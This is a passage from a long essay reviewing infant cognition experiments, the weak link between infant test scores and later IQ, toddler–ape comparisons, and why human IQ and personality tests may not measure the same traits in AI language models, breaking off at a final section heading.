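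Infants might also make the A-not-B error, reaching for A after seeing an object hidden at B, because they misunderstand what the adult is telling them. József Topál and colleagues found that 81% of infants made the error when the experimenter smiled and talked to them, 48% when she sat sideways and ignored them, and 41% when they couldn't see her at all. Dunn and Bremner point out that the last two figures are close to what random reaching would produce, so the odd situation may have distracted the infants. In their own study of 48 nine-month-olds, the experimenter stayed in place and changed only where she looked. Few infants made the error when she looked at B, but infants kept making it for longer when she looked at A.

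Many researchers now use the task to measure memory and self-control instead. *Executive functioning in the first 24 months* (Ramos, Pereira and Baptista, 2026) found 53 papers that did so. Roitblat's warning about passing a test also applies to failing this one. Nine-month-olds do make the error, but it is weak evidence that they lack a concept of lasting objects, because an infant who has the concept could fail for many other reasons.

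### What looking times reveal

Looking demands much less of an infant than reaching does. In a habituation experiment, the infant sees the same event repeatedly until it gets bored. Experimenters commonly stop when the infant's average looking time over three trials has fallen to half its average over the first three. They then change something. If the infant looks longer again, it has noticed the change.

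A violation-of-expectation experiment compares how long infants look at a possible event and an impossible one. If they look longer at the impossible event, researchers infer that the infants expected something else. Researchers often call this reaction surprise, but *Developments in young infants' reasoning about occluded objects* uses the word only for heightened attention or interest and makes no claim about what the infant feels.

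In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) showed infants a screen that swung up and over through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Once the infants were bored with it, the experimenters put a box behind the screen, where the rising screen would hide it. In the possible event, the screen stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone. The impossible event repeated the movement the infants had already seen many times. An infant who forgot about the box and only liked new movements should therefore have looked longer at the possible event, but the infants looked longer at the impossible one.

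Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated this experiment with younger infants. In the main experiment, 24 infants aged about four and a half months also looked longer at the impossible event. At three and a half months, only the infants who had habituated quickly did so. Infants who saw the same movements without a box showed no such preference.

Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) proposed a simpler explanation. Infants often prefer a familiar sight until they have finished taking it in, and only then turn to new ones. In one of their experiments, 52 infants aged five and a half months saw a screen turn either three or seven times, with no box behind it. Those who had seen it turn only three times were more likely to prefer the familiar movement. Baillargeon's infants may also have been still getting used to the full swing. But then we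 would expect mainly slow habituators to prefer the full swing, and at three and a half months Baillargeon found that preference in the fast ones. The familiarity explanation must also account for why the box made a difference. One possibility is that it gave infants more to take in.

Experiments with quite different displays point the same way. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) describes one in which Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues showed four-month-olds a ball falling behind a screen, through a gap in a surface, and onto the floor below. The infants then looked longer when a ball too large for the gap seemed to have fallen through it. In an experiment on causation, Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble showed six-month-olds a film of a red brick hitting a green one, which moved off at once. Other infants saw the same film with a short pause before the green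 brick moved, so that the collision didn't seem to cause the movement. When the experimenters ran both films backwards, the infants who had seen the film without the pause showed more renewed interest. Reversal changed the order and direction of movement equally in both films, but it swapped the bricks' roles as cause and effect only in the film without the pause.

In 1998 the psychologist Marshall Haith argued that researchers who relied on looking times were too quick to credit infants with reasoning. Longer looking shows that an infant has detected a difference between two displays, but a preference for something new or familiar, or a fading sensory trace of the hidden object, might be enough to explain it. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, found that looking times can be ambiguous. Six-month-olds looked longer both when the experimenters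 secretly switched an object for another and when they openly presented a new one, but how often the infants looked at the adults differed between the two cases. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm* used pupil size instead and found that 18-month-olds expected a hidden object to still be there, but found no evidence of this in ten-month-olds.

Haith's objection is strongest when applied to a single experiment, because it would take several separate low-level explanations to cover the results with the screen, the ball and the bricks. Even so, none of these results establishes that a four-month-old believes in lasting objects the way an adult does.

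### Adding and subtracting dolls

Karen Wynn's 1992 experiment attracted even more attention because it seemed to show that infants can do arithmetic. As Wynn explained to Education Week (1992), the infants watched a hand place a Mickey Mouse doll on a small stage. A screen went up to hide it, and the hand put a second doll behind the screen. The screen came down to show either one doll or two. According to India Environment Portal's *And now calculating babies*, Wynn tested 32 infants with an average age of five months, half on 1 + 1 and half on 2 − 1, and gave each infant six test trials. Both groups looked longer at the wrong number of dolls.

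Carey (2002) notes in *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants* that many laboratories have repeated the result. Its meaning is less clear. The wrong answer always matches the number of dolls the infant first sees, which is one in the addition and two in the subtraction. Leslie Cohen and Kathryn Marks pointed out that a preference for the familiar would therefore produce the same pattern. Carey thinks their explanation is plausible but far from proven. In a further experiment, Wynn had tested whether infants expect 1 + 1 to make exactly two, and they looked longer at three dolls than at two. Familiarity with a single doll doesn't explain that, although three dolls also give an infant more to look at.

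The result also depends on the statistical analysis. Moore and Cocas (2006), in *Perception Precedes Computation*, reproduced it using Wynn's relatively lenient analysis, but a different analysis showed that boys and girls behaved differently and that the boys did not behave as Wynn's theory predicts.

Other researchers accept that the infants had an expectation but doubt that it was about number. Simon, Hespos and Rochat replicated Wynn's finding in *Do infants understand simple arithmetic* and suggested that the infants might only know that objects don't appear from nowhere or vanish. Lisa Feigenson, Susan Carey and Spelke tested whether infants keep track of the total amount of stuff rather than the number of objects. Science News' *Numbers in Mind* reports that six-month-olds saw two small Lego toys go behind a screen. When the researcher raised the screen, the infants showed little interest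 in one large toy with the same total area as the two small ones, but looked longer at two large toys, even though two was the right number.

The claim about arithmetic is therefore doubtful. But an infant who expects a certain amount of Lego behind a screen is also keeping hidden things in mind. Familiarity is the only one of these explanations that doesn't require that ability.

### Banging the ball and dropping the car

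Infants stare at events that seem impossible, and Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson reported in 2015 that such events also help them learn. They tested 110 eleven-month-old infants. Some saw a ball roll down a ramp and apparently pass through a solid wall, while others saw the wall stop it. The experimenters then tried to teach the infants that the ball made a particular sound. The infants who had seen the ball apparently pass through the wall learned this better.

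In another part of the study, infants could choose between the object they had been watching and a new toy. Those who had seen the object do something seemingly impossible spent more time exploring it. They tended to bang a ball against things if it had seemed to pass through a wall, and to drop a toy car if it had seemed to float in the air.

A preference for looking at familiar or novel displays doesn't easily explain this, because it gives no reason for infants to bang one object and drop the other. Of the three experiments, this one provides the best evidence that infants use their expectations to find out more about the world. It is limited as evidence about where those expectations come from, because an eleven-month-old has already spent months handling and dropping things.

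### Helpers and hinderers

Benson-Tilsen's idea of a world also includes other minds, which are not among Piaget's four concepts. Amanda Woodward repeatedly showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. In her 1998 report, infants of six and nine months looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to a new place for the same toy. They seemed to care more about which toy the person wanted than about the path of the hand.

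In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with eyes that appeared to be trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for either character, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. The researchers suggested that this preference might be a foundation for morality.

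Later attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. The largest attempt, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), involved 37 laboratories on five continents. They tested 1,018 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, and could use the data from 567. Only 49.34% preferred the helper, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up, which wasn't reliably different from chance either.

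In the original study, 26 of 28 infants (93%) showed the preference. Even if only a third of the 567 infants had been in the condition with the climber, the standard error would be under four percentage points, so the data rule out a preference anywhere near that strong in this version of the test.

Hamlin and colleagues think infants may still prefer helpers in other situations. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) showed infants puppets that either returned a lost ball or took it away. They measured where the infants looked, over Zoom, instead of which puppet they reached for. The infants looked more at the helpers, but the preference became unreliable when a puppet behaved differently one time in five. The paper also cites pooled analyses that still find an overall preference after including the failed replications. But the infants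 were older than most of those in the large study, and the task and measure were different, so the new result does not confirm the old one. There is better evidence that infants understand simple goals than that they judge character.

### Knowledge from the start

Spelke has the most influential explanation of how infants know so much so early. In her book *What Babies Know* (2022), she describes six systems of core knowledge, which deal with objects, places, number, geometric forms, agents and social beings. Each covers a limited set of facts, such as that solid things move along connected paths and don't pass through each other. In her view, this knowledge is built in, and infants use it to learn everything else. Language later lets children combine knowledge from these systems into new concepts. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, mention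 that other researchers think infants learn this core knowledge very early.

Experiments on animals provide good evidence for Spelke's view. Experimenters can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, which would be unethical with a baby. Chicks that have never seen one object hide another still look for a hidden object behind a screen large enough to conceal it. So evolution can give an animal this kind of knowledge, although the experiments don't show that it has done so for humans.

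Critics have concentrated on claims about newborns and very young infants. Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, point out that researchers can infer what infants know only from their movements. In adults, the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, helps to control movement, and reasoning about things like number depends heavily on it. But the cortex doesn't control movement at birth. In rats, electrical stimulation of the motor cortex produces no movement until about 25 days after birth. In kittens under 60 days old, it produces movement at only 5% of the sites tested, compared with about 67% in adult cats. Babies who have a stroke around birth usually show no disability for at least six months, whereas the same damage can paralyse an adult immediately. Blumberg and Adolph estimate that the human cortex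 begins to control movement between three and six months after birth.

If they are right, older parts of the brain control a newborn's eye movements. In that case, either those parts also produce the supposed knowledge, which would mean it isn't an early form of adult knowledge, or the eye movements don't indicate knowledge at all.

In *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) reply that adult thought also depends on constant exchange between the cortex and the structures beneath it. They argue that a young infant's cortex is already organised much like an adult's, and that its influence on behaviour might start weak and grow gradually. They admit that this goes well beyond the data, as does the opposing view. In *Infant action and cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) answer that the animal evidence shows no such early influence, but they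 concede that nobody has done the relevant stimulation experiments on eye movements in any species.

The dispute affects some experiments much more than others. On this account, the cortex had barely begun to control the eyes of Baillargeon's youngest infants, Wynn's infants were in the middle of the transition, and Stahl and Feigenson's were well past it. Blumberg and Adolph themselves say that claims that would be extraordinary for newborns may be ordinary for one-year-olds. Their argument therefore seriously challenges the idea that core knowledge is present at birth, but it gives little reason to doubt that children have it by their first birthday.

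### Learning like a scientist, and learning with a body

Alison Gopnik agrees with Piaget that children construct their knowledge, but thinks they do it more like scientists. They form theories about how things work, predict what should happen and revise the theory when it doesn't. Stahl and Feigenson's infants, who dropped the car that had seemed to float, behaved much as she would expect. In another example, reported by Hyowon Gweon, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz in 2010, an experimenter took three blue balls from a box and showed 15-month-olds that they squeaked. If most of the balls in the box were blue, the infants tended to squeeze a yellow ball too, expecting it to squeak. If most were yellow, they were less likely to squeeze it. Someone who takes three blue balls in a row from a mostly yellow box has probably chosen them for a reason, and the infants behaved as if they had taken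 this into account.

Infants, like scientists, must start with theories to revise. Gopnik's account allows for some built-in knowledge as long as experience can overturn it, whereas Spelke's core systems stay much the same throughout life.

Linda Smith and Karen Adolph emphasise what infants do with their bodies. Infants who can sit up without help have both hands free, and *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* reports that they spend more time handling objects and facing their caregivers, who in turn give them more chances to learn. Learning to crawl seems to help infants search for hidden objects. Rosanne Kermoian and Joseph Campos found in 1988 that infants of eight and a half months who could crawl on hands and knees, or had spent time moving around in a wheeled baby walker, searched better than those who had done neither. The infants in walkers hadn't matured enough to crawl,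 which suggests that moving around itself helped. But nobody had assigned infants to walkers at random, so their families may have differed in other ways.

Infants get a great deal of experience. Adolph and colleagues filmed children between 12 and 19 months at play and reported in 2012 that they averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. In six active hours, that comes to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls. Day-long recordings of American families, published by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues in 2017, picked up about 12,000 words a day from adults near a young child, or some 4.5 million a year. An infant who is awake for ten hours a day sees for 3,650 hours a year. Much of this experience is repetitive. Smith and her colleagues put cameras on infants' heads and found that a few kinds of object, such as tables, chairs and cups, appeared often at mealtimes, while most kinds were rare. Several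 groups have trained AI models on such recordings to find out how much can be learned from such experience.

Figures like these make learning from experience more believable, but they don't show which experiences are necessary. In 1973 Claire Kopp and Julie Shaperman described a child born without limbs whose thinking had developed normally despite very little chance to handle objects. So crawling and grasping may be the usual way to learn about objects but not the only one.

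These accounts differ in how much the child constructs. Piaget and Smith hold that an infant builds its concept of an object from its own experience, as Benson-Tilsen supposes, whereas Spelke holds that the infant begins with that concept and constructs only later ones. If Spelke is right, evolution supplied much of what the infant would otherwise have to learn, and a learner without the same start might need far more experience to reach the same point. The experiments described here can't settle which account is right, because most tested infants who had already been watching the world for several months.

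### Which abilities everyone acquires

Most infant research draws on a narrow range of families. Dunn and Bremner's nine-month-olds, for example, were mostly white, middle-class babies born in one English hospital. Claims about all human infants therefore need evidence from other populations.

There is some evidence that Piaget's earliest stages are universal. In the 1970s, Pierre Dasen and colleagues gave Piaget's infant tasks to Baoulé children in Ivory Coast, who went through the same stages in the same order as French children and reached some of them earlier. Everyday life provides even stronger evidence, because adults in every known society put things away and find them again, which would be impossible without an idea of lasting objects. Luo and colleagues also cite evidence that even very remote peoples share the basic abilities that Spelke describes. For instance, the Mundurucu of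 the Amazon have no words for exact numbers above about five, but can compare large sets of dots approximately.

Piaget's later stages appear to be less universal. Children usually reach the third of his four broad periods at about seven. They then understand, for example, that spreading out a row of coins doesn't change how many there are, which Piaget called conservation. In some communities with little schooling, Dasen found that many children passed such tests years later than children in Geneva, and that some adolescents and adults didn't pass them at all. A little training often improved their answers, so some of them may have had the ability but misunderstood the question. The last period, in which people reason systematically about hypothetical possibilities, depends even more on schooling and on familiarity with the subject. Piaget accepted in 1972 that people might reach it only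 in their own line of work, and many educated adults fail his tests of it.

So only the first part of Piaget's sequence consists of abilities all humans share. These include keeping track of hidden objects but not designing a controlled experiment, which many people would fail to do, just as a machine might.

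## Whether infant abilities and IQ measure the same thing

If IQ tests miss the abilities that infants develop, an infant who develops them early will not necessarily have a high IQ later. Psychologists have checked this many times, usually hoping to identify early which children would need extra help. The evidence is less direct than it looks, because infant tests, like IQ tests, rank children against others of the same age. Such a test can show that one baby found a hidden toy a month before another, but it doesn't measure how much both gained by knowing that the toy still existed.

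### Infant scales and later IQ

The best-known infant test is the Bayley Scales of Infant Development, by the American psychologist Nancy Bayley. An examiner hands over things like blocks and cups and records what the baby can do with them. Some items closely resemble Piaget's search tasks.

Bayley found in 1949 that scores in infancy had almost no relation to later ones. When Claire Kopp and Robert McCall reviewed the research in 1982, the median correlation between tests in the first six months and IQ at two to four years was 0.21, so the two shared about 4% of their variation. The median correlation with IQ at five to seven years was close to zero.

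Older children's scores are much more stable. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 205 studies that had tested a total of 87,408 people at least twice each. Stability was low in preschool children, rose quickly during childhood and stayed high from late adolescence. The paper cites an earlier analysis in which the correlation between tests six years apart rose from just over 0.2 in infancy to over 0.7 by the age of 12. In Scotland, IQ at 11 correlated at 0.54 with IQ at 90, so an eleven-year-old's score predicts IQ at 90 better than a baby's score predicts IQ at six or seven.

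Children's scores on the Bayley scales are poor predictors even of their later scores on the same scales. *A longitudinal study of the predictive validity of the Bayley-III* tested 55 children six times between 4 and 36 months of age. Cognitive scores at seven months predicted those at ten and thirteen months, but scores from thirteen months onwards did not predict later ones. With so few children, a correlation below about 0.27 would not have been statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak relationship.

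The ranking claim predicts these results, but there are other explanations. Babies get tired and hungry, which makes their scores unreliable. Seitz, Attig and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Habituation-Dishabituation Tasks in NEPS Starting Cohort 1*, suggest that infant tests predict poorly because they concentrate on sensory and motor skills, which may be unstable. A baby who stacks blocks early might simply have good hand control. The age at which babies learn a skill may also matter little. Nearly all healthy toddlers can find a hidden toy, and those who learned a few weeks late may not be behind in anything else.

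### Boredom, novelty and curiosity

How infants pay attention predicts later IQ better. In the habituation experiments described earlier, some infants get bored with a picture sooner than others, and some show a stronger preference for a new one. In *A meta-analysis of infant habituation and recognition memory performance* (1993), Robert McCall and Michael Carriger combined studies that measured these differences in the first year and IQ between the ages of one and eight. The median correlation was 0.45. The average weighted by sample size was 0.36, which suggests that larger studies tended to find weaker links.

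Among infants with no particular medical risk, these measures consistently predicted IQ better than standard infant scales did. But they did not consistently predict it better than the parents' education and social position did.

Seitz and colleagues cite later meta-analyses by McCall and by Michael Kavšek, and give correlations of 0.45 for habituation and 0.39 for renewed interest in something new. Individual studies have found much lower correlations. In some that Seitz and colleagues describe, habituation at three months correlated at most 0.21 with IQ four years later.

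The true relationship could be stronger than these figures, because infants' attention is hard to measure reliably. When researchers gave the Fagan Test of Infant Intelligence, which scores preference for novelty, to the same babies at 27 and 29 weeks, the two sets of scores hardly agreed. If the infant measure had a reliability of 0.4 and the IQ test 0.9, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.36, by the formula for unreliable measures given earlier.

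Even a strong correlation wouldn't mean that IQ tests measure an infant's knowledge of objects. An infant who gets bored quickly may just take in pictures quickly. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) analysed 76 studies and found that infants respond separately to how new something looks and to whether it violates their expectations. Baillargeon and others used the second response as evidence that infants understand hidden objects, but the measures that predict IQ mostly rely on the first.

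A measure of curiosity comes closer to the way infants learn about the world. de Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025), in *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, used an experiment in which eight-month-olds saw a shape disappear and then reappear in one of four places on a screen. It appeared in one place more often than in the others, so each appearance gave the infants some information about where to expect it next. The researchers calculated how much by comparing the probabilities before and after:

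$$\text{information gain} = \sum_i p_i^{\text{after}} \log_2 \frac{p_i^{\text{after}}}{p_i^{\text{before}}}$$

At first, each place has a probability of 25%. If seeing the shape in the top left corner raises that corner to 40% and lowers the others to 20%, the gain is

$$0.4 \log_2 1.6 + 3 \times 0.2 \log_2 0.8 \approx 0.08 \text{ bits}$$

Infants generally looked longer when there was more to learn, but some adjusted their looking to the information much more than others. In the 60 children tested again at three and a half, this sensitivity was related to IQ. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that it was unrelated to how fast infants habituated. The finding needs repeating because the sample was small, most of the parents were highly educated, and the team departed from its registered plan in three ways. If the finding holds up, IQ partly reflects how readily children learn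 from new events, and therefore how they construct a world as well as how fast they see.

### From seven months to thirty years

*Stability of general cognitive ability from infancy to adulthood* (Gustavson, Borriello and colleagues, 2025), the longest follow-up, used data on 1,098 Colorado twins tested from the age of seven months until about 30. Two infant measures, neither of which covers what a baby knows about the world, predicted adult ability. They were preference for new objects (a correlation of 0.16) and the tester's judgement of how well the baby stayed on task (0.18).

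Each of these measures explains about 3% of the variation in adult scores. University of Colorado Boulder's *What does a baby's babbling tell you about future intelligence?* (2025) reports about 13% for the infant tests as a whole. The two best measures together would explain less than half of that, even if they didn't overlap, so it is safer to rely on the separate correlations.

General ability tests became more predictive soon afterwards. Correlations between ages rose from 0.39 for the earliest tests, at one to two years, to 0.85 for the latest. Gustavson and colleagues compared identical twins with fraternal twins and estimated that genetic influences already present by age three explained 22% of the differences between adults, and that the environment twins shared at one to two years explained another 10%.

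They also used polygenic scores, which add up the effects of thousands of small DNA differences associated with ability or education in adults. These scores predicted ability from the age of one or two, but not the twins' results at seven and nine months. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) found a similar pattern in 10,000 British children. A polygenic score predicted very little of the variation in ability in the earliest years, but 12% by early adulthood.

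A person's DNA stays the same, so either the early tests are too noisy to show its influence or they measure something different from adult IQ. Like heritability, polygenic scores don't capture the effects of DNA that everyone shares.

### When Piaget's tasks act like an IQ test

There is good evidence that some of the abilities Piaget studied are related to IQ. Lloyd Humphreys and Charles Parsons argued in a 1979 paper that Piagetian tasks measure intelligence and that intelligence tests assess cognitive development. They reanalysed the results of children and teenagers who had taken both kinds of test, and found that much the same general factor underlay both. In 1985 Humphreys and two colleagues proposed a set of Piagetian tasks as a test of general intelligence. Arthur Jensen's 1980 survey of the research put the average correlation between Piagetian tests and IQ at about 0.5, far higher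 than the correlation between the Bayley scales and IQ.

The sample that Humphreys and Parsons used included many young people with intellectual disabilities, and mixing groups like this raises correlations. Suppose that two tests have a correlation of $r$ within each of two equally large groups, and that the groups' averages are $d$ standard deviations apart on both tests. The correlation in the combined sample is then

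$$r_{\text{combined}} = \frac{r + d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4}$$

If $r$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 3, the combined correlation is 0.85. This may explain part of the strong relationship in their data, but it doesn't explain why ordinary schoolchildren also show a moderate one.

The children in this research were at ages when some had mastered the tasks and others hadn't. Like Binet's task of pointing to one's nose, a conservation test such as the one with the row of coins can rank children of the right age but not educated adults. The test reflects how early children acquire the concept, and those who acquire it early tend to do well on IQ tests.

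In *Cognitive Development in Retarded and Nonretarded Persons*, Weisz and Zigler (1979) reviewed research on the related hypothesis that people with and without intellectual disabilities pass through Piaget's stages in the same order, but at different speeds and with different final limits. Most of the studies supported it. So differences in speed can disappear once everyone has caught up, as with finding hidden toys, or become permanent when some people never reach a later stage.

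Humphreys has therefore shown that a test of how children develop can also rank them. This is evidence against the view that IQ has nothing to do with how children construct their knowledge. But most of the tasks are for school-age children, and some measure abilities that not everyone acquires. They do not measure how much of an adult's intelligence consists of the knowledge, held since infancy, that the world contains objects and people. To estimate that, we would have to compare humans with something that lacks this knowledge.

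### Toddlers and apes

Other apes, the obvious comparison, have much of the same knowledge. Seed and Tomasello (2010) report that all primates do well on tests of hidden objects up to Piaget's fourth or fifth stage. But giving apes and children the same tasks can still reveal abilities that nearly all children have and apes largely lack.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared apes and children on an unusually large scale. They gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about space, quantities and causes, and six social tasks were about learning from others, communicating with them and understanding what they see and want. The children should have done better on both kinds of task if humans simply have more general intelligence, but mainly on the social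 tasks if humans evolved special skills for learning from their culture.

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68% on the physical tasks, and orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children averaged 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%. Individual tasks varied much more:

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering where a reward is | 91% | 95% | 85% |
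| Tracking a reward through a move they can't see | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Solving a problem after watching a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The largest gap was in learning from a demonstration. Most children can do this at two and a half, so it is a good candidate for an ability that humans share and that an adult IQ test would hardly measure.

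Human experimenters gave all the tests, which might have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with these social tasks gave similar results when the apes dealt with their own species. They also found that the children were shyer than the apes about new people and objects. Age is a more serious limitation, because the study compares toddlers with much more experienced chimpanzees, which were ten years old on average. Humans could still have a general advantage in physical reasoning that appears later. The children also did better on three tasks that involved judging causes, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might specialise in understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

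The results nevertheless count against the simplest version of Yudkowsky's view, in which one improvement to general learning put humans ahead at everything. They fit Miller's idea of a collection of abilities better. A general advantage could still develop from the social one, because a child who learns easily from others can learn mathematics, engineering and much else that no chimpanzee learns.

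### Gaps between species and factors within them

Herrmann and colleagues also compared how much individuals varied, relative to the average of their species. They found no significant difference in this variation between the species, even though the children's average score on the social tasks was about twice the apes'. A researcher could not have inferred this gap from the spread of chimpanzees' and children's scores alone.

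In *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities* (2010), the same group looked for factors within each species, using 15 of the tasks and the same numbers of children and chimpanzees. Spatial tasks formed a similar factor in both species. The chimpanzees had one other factor, which covered all the remaining tasks, whereas the children had separate factors for physical and social tasks. The researchers took this as further evidence that humans have evolved specialised social skills.

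A social factor in children's scores is a different kind of evidence from the gap in average scores between children and apes. It means that children who do well on one social task tend to do well on others, independently of how they do on physical tasks. It doesn't mean that children are good at social tasks. If every child had exactly the same excellent social skills, the gap between children and apes would remain, but the children's social factor would disappear. Chimpanzees could also have a strong social factor and still do badly on every social task. In the factor model, a gap between species can lie entirely in the constant, which factor analysis within one species ignores.

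If a researcher put both species into one analysis, the gap between them would itself produce a factor. Two tasks that are unrelated within each species ($r = 0$) would have a correlation of 0.5 in the combined data if the species were two standard deviations apart on both. A factor across species can therefore reflect average differences between species, even when no such factor exists within any of them. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland found such a factor across 62 primate species in 2011. Species with many reports of tool use also tended to have many reports of innovation and of learning from one another. This is evidence that these abilities evolved together, but it does not establish that a chimpanzee who uses tools well will also learn well from others.

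Researchers have found general factors within animal species too. In 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues trained 56 mice on five learning tasks with very different demands, including finding their way and avoiding a shock. Mice that learned one task quickly tended to learn the others quickly, and a single factor accounted for 38% of the variation. In 2016, Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams found a weaker general factor in 68 border collies. *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains* describes six tasks that researchers gave repeatedly to 48 apes from four species over a year and a half. Stable differences between individuals predicted performance better than passing circumstances or group characteristics did.

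The evidence for a general factor in animals is still fairly weak. In 2020, Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities. The average was 0.185, compared with 0.67 between the French and English marks in Spearman's data. Animal tests often consist of only a few trials, so measurement error probably accounts for some of the difference.

Even a weak general factor in mice is a problem for Yudkowsky's suggestion that *g* is some evidence of the capacity that separates humans from chimpanzees. If mice that learn one thing quickly also tend to learn others quickly, a species can have a general factor without anything like human intelligence.

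## What an IQ score means when the test-taker is an AI

According to one claim, comparing a machine's IQ score with people's scores doesn't show whether the machine has the abilities that all those people share. Researchers have tried to compare machines with people by giving both the same tasks, as psychologists do with toddlers and apes. IQ tests seem convenient for this because thousands of people have already taken them.

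### A short program with an average IQ

In February 2011, IBM's question-answering computer Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, responded by challenging programmers to build a machine that could earn a real IQ score on a set of tests that he and his colleagues would choose. At the challenge's first level, the programmers would know what kinds of test to expect and could prepare the machine for them. At the second, the machine would have to work out by itself how to do unfamiliar kinds of test.

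The computer scientists David Dowe and José Hernández-Orallo replied in 2012 that a program had already come close to passing the first level. Pritika Sanghi and Dowe had written it in 2003 in fewer than a thousand lines of code, with separate rules for common types of question, such as continuing a series of numbers. It scored near the human average on several published IQ tests, although it did much worse on some others. It could do nothing else, and nobody thought it was as intelligent as an average person. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that IQ tests are not for machines, at least not yet. They wanted tests that would apply equally to people, animals and computers, based on a mathematical measure of a problem's complexity.

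Detterman's second level partly answers Sanghi and Dowe, because their program would have failed any kind of question they hadn't written rules for. Today's language models can attempt almost any question, so their scores are harder to dismiss. We need a more general way to decide when a score means the same thing for two kinds of test-taker.

### When two groups can share a test

Psychologists already had this problem with people who speak different languages or grew up in different countries. Their answer is to check for measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition:

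$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

Here $X$ is the score, $\xi$ is the trait, $g$ is the group and $F$ is the distribution of scores. The equation means that once we know someone's level of the trait, also knowing their group doesn't help us predict their score.

In the factor model, we can compare two groups' scores only if the loading and the constant are the same in both groups. A weaker condition, called metric invariance, requires only equal loadings.

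Suppose an English vocabulary test has a loading of 8 for all children, but a constant of 100 for those who grew up speaking English and 85 for those who grew up speaking Spanish. A Spanish-speaking child who is one standard deviation above average on the trait will score about 85 + 8 = 93. A psychologist using the English speakers' constant would calculate (93 − 100)/8 and conclude that the child is almost one standard deviation *below* average. The test can still rank Spanish speakers against one another, because the loading is right, but it can't compare them with English speakers.

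The constant is an even bigger problem with machines, because it includes the contribution of shared abilities. In the earlier example, the average person scored 100 on a test, and 40 of those points came from being able to keep track of objects. A machine without that ability would lose the 40 points. But if it had learned from thousands of similar puzzles in its training data, it might gain them back and score 100. We can't use the norms to distinguish this machine from an average person, because they come entirely from people who can keep track of objects.

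### GPT-4's hundred personality tests

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a human test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor might display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean the robot was dead. Their worked example is a personality test, so it is only indirect evidence about IQ.

The test has 60 statements, such as "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", and people rate how far they agree with each. It measures five traits, one of which is open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the statement about being inventive had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness. With standardised scores, the square of the loading is the share of variance that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variance in people's answers to that statement. Sühr and colleagues then gave the test to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred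 times, with some randomness in its answers. The statement's loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness explained only about 6% of the variance. They had to exclude 18 of the 60 statements from the analysis because GPT-4 rated them the same way every time.

A researcher who looked only at average scores could easily have missed this. Human averages on the five traits range from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. The test also includes reversed statements, for which a rating of 4 counts as 2. If half the statements are reversed, a machine that answers 4 to everything averages 3, which is within the range of human averages.

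One weakness of this comparison is that the 470 people really differed from one another, whereas the hundred sets of answers came from one model and differed by chance. Molenaar showed that patterns found between people often don't hold within one person, so a hundred questionnaires from a single human might not produce the loadings found across people either. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is disputable, but they add that measurement invariance also failed when researchers created more variation, for instance by telling the model to play different characters.

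Testing many models would be a fairer comparison, but nobody has settled what a representative sample would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from the same few originals. The example is therefore too limited to fully support the demand in the paper's title. It shows that one test doesn't work the same way for one model as for people, and that researchers have to check whether a test does before they interpret a machine's score as a human trait.

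### What passing a test tells us

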